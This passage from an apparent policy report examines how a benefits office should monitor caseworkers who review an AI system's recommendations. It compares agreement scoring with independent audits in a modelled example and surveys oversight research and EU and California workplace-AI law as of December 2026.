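The office can reduce this problem by rechecking a random sample of flags that nobody contested. When an appeal succeeds, the office should correct the caseworker's record and look for the same mistake in other caseworkers' scores. The person deciding the appeal should have the authority to change the score and should not have been involved in setting it.

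The decision to allow appeals has the least experimental support of the seven. In two of the earlier studies, people who felt fairly treated responded differently to monitoring, but neither study varied the right to appeal. The case for appeals rests more on fairness and on the fact that every monitor will sometimes be wrong.

### Comparing the two designs

The earlier model of a reviewer gives a rough idea of how much the design could matter. It again assumes that the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and that the second AI makes 40 of the same mistakes and never faults a correct recommendation. Under agreement scoring, the caseworker overrides when she is more than 83% sure the AI is wrong, and the pressure to work quickly is also assumed to lower her sensitivity from 2 to 1.5. Under independent audits, her sensitivity stays at 2 and she overrides when she is more than 50% sure.

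| Per 1,000 claims | Agreement scoring | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she corrects | 4 | 46 |
| Correct recommendations she overturns | Fewer than 1 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | 97 | 70 |
| Flags she would get from the second AI | 60 | 67 |

Without any review, 100 wrong decisions would reach claimants, so the hurried caseworker prevents only three of them. But she would get fewer flags from the second AI than the careful caseworker and finish sooner, so a manager who had only those scores would prefer her.

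These figures depend on the assumptions, especially the fall in sensitivity, which is a guess. If speed did not affect sensitivity, the caseworker under agreement scoring would correct 18 errors and leave 83 wrong decisions. The audit design would still do better, but its advantage would be about half as large.

Independent audits take a lot of staff time. If each takes half an hour, auditing 50 of a caseworker's 500 monthly claims and rechecking the disputed ones takes about 28 hours a month, so the office would need roughly one full-time auditor for every six caseworkers. If careful review also adds seven minutes per claim, the caseworker works another 58 hours. The office would then use about six and a half hours of work for each wrong decision it avoided. That may be worthwhile if a wrong refusal leaves a family unable to pay its rent, but not if the mistake is a few euros that the office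 can easily correct.

The careful caseworker also overturns 16 correct recommendations, so some claimants get a wrong decision that they would not have got under agreement scoring. All claimants may also wait longer. Another problem is that auditors in a small office will probably recognise whose claims they are checking.

The office could save money by auditing 2% of approvals and overrides instead of 10%. The caseworker's threshold would stay at 50%, because it depends on the ratio between the two audit rates. But she would have less reason to take care, and the office would need five times as long to collect the same evidence about her work. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, the office should ask whether she needs to review every claim, since she would find very few of the remaining errors.

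### Research on how to organise oversight

Research on human oversight supports parts of the audit design, though it has focused more on how people monitor AI systems than on how employers should monitor those people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework based on a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and by that standard a high rate of agreement with the AI is not evidence of good oversight.

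The framework separates a task from its oversight and allows several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report, a developer might look for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the model retrained. The benefits office likewise needs someone to look for patterns across claims, because a caseworker who sees one claim at a time may not notice that the AI keeps misreading the same form.

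Gaube and colleagues address checks on people's decisions. Their radiology example includes software that records diagnoses for audits and a senior radiologist who examines them. They recognise that human intervention can introduce errors, which is a good argument for monitoring overseers. They cover responsibilities, time and communication in the example, but do not specify what should happen to a radiologist whose decisions fail the audit.

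In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how overseers experience their work. In four workshops, people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they thought the AI was weak, or to focus on borderline cases.

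The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues. A benefits office could meet some of these needs by letting caseworkers spend longer on doubtful claims and discuss them together, both of which are discouraged by agreement scoring with a time target.

Faas and colleagues also draw on a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job well. Agreement scoring leaves the caseworker able to override but less motivated to do so. However, the workshops were small and were meant to find out what people need from an interface. They did not test whether a score or a penalty would change how well anyone checked.

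### The law in December 2026

Several new laws deal with parts of this design, but many of their main requirements do not apply yet.

| Rule | Main effect | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans most AI emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricts automated monitoring on labour platforms and requires human review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
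| California AB 1883 | Bans AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Requires a person to corroborate automated discipline | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Require human oversight of high-risk AI and notice to workers | 2 December 2027 for employment and benefits systems |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The benefits office would therefore need human oversight of both the AI that recommends decisions and the AI that scores the caseworker.

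These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them by 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use old scoring software for years without these duties, as long as its design did not change significantly.

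*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article does not mention scores or penalties for overseers. A caseworker who is scored on agreement with the system could therefore be able to override it but have a strong reason not to. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for giving little attention to overseers' responsibilities.

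Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker who gets a warning for correct overrides arguably lacks authority or support, but the article does not settle the point. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to *Article 26* on the European Commission's site.

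In the meantime, employers have a weaker duty to train staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 4, which requires employers to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it. EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions.

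The ban on emotion recognition applies now. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Wolters Kluwer article *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban covers the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal, but does not cover the emotions of customers. A call centre might therefore try to judge an agent by how angry her callers sound. That would be a poor measure of her work, since agents who handle complaints get angrier callers however well they do the job.

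#### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps, and the people who work through them, including the self-employed. It would not cover the benefits office. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and workers' practical rights depend on how their country has done so.

The directive bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, their private conversations, or anything they do while not offering or performing work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker.

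Under the directive, platforms must also give the people who oversee the software the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. These rules address the problem of the monitored overseer more directly than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. A similar rule would give the caseworker a defence against a warning for a justified override, although she might still have to prove that the override was the reason for it.

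#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Two of them, SB 947 and AB 1883, directly concern AI monitoring. SB 951 requires employers to disclose AI's role in certain mass layoffs, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

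SB 947 forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), adds that employers who rely *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, and may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice and the name or contact details of someone she can ask about the decision. She can also request a description of the data about her. The law covers state and local government, so it would apply to a county benefits office.

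A weakness of the corroboration rule is that the reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the software's output instead of other evidence, such as the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If a program transcribed a call incorrectly, a manager who reads only the transcript will confirm the mistake. The notice gives the employee somebody to contact, which should help people like the Californian workers who could not find out whom to appeal to, but it does not give the employee a right to a new decision.

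SB 947 also forbids employers to use an automated system to break employment or civil-rights laws, to infer an employee's legally protected characteristics, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. But its corroboration and notice rules apply only to discipline and termination, and the law does not define discipline. If an employer took away the caseworker's better-paid claims because of a low agreement score, it might say that it was allocating work rather than disciplining her.

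AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that recognise or predict employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), sets no start date, and California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*). The ban is not limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover software that infers emotions from chat messages, which the EU ban does not cover. However, the law permits tools "to ensure safety", and it is not entirely clear whether these could include tools that infer emotions.

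Employers in the state must also comply with regulations against discrimination by automated employment systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

### Objections from employers and workers

Employers object mainly to cost and legal risk. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The California Hospital Association's page on *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* lists it as an opponent of that bill. EU lawmakers accepted part of the cost argument and postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance harder than expected.

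Monitoring also has benefits that badly designed rules could reduce. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) notes that employers adopt automated systems to raise productivity or cut costs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) acknowledges that these systems can work with an efficiency and scale far beyond human abilities. An employer might reasonably add that reviews take time in urgent cases, and that workers who know exactly how a monitor works can game it more easily. SB 947 partly addresses the first concern, because its definition of corroboration is flexible enough to allow a quick check. On the second, it requires a description of the employee's own data but does not require the employer to publish its scoring method.

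Workers' representatives argue that a person should be responsible for decisions about someone's livelihood. In *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a report of the governor's announcement, the union leader Lorena Gonzalez says the laws "begin to put guardrails on AI at work". Unions had also supported SB 7, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, and two provisions that the legislature removed from SB 947. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have entitled workers to a copy of the past 12 months of their data and allowed them to sue for damages.

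Enforcement therefore depends largely on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The basic civil penalty is $500 per violation. In the deterrence model, if a proper human check costs an employer $100, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below 20%. Employers risk losing more than the $500, however, because courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The law also makes violations easier to prove. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.
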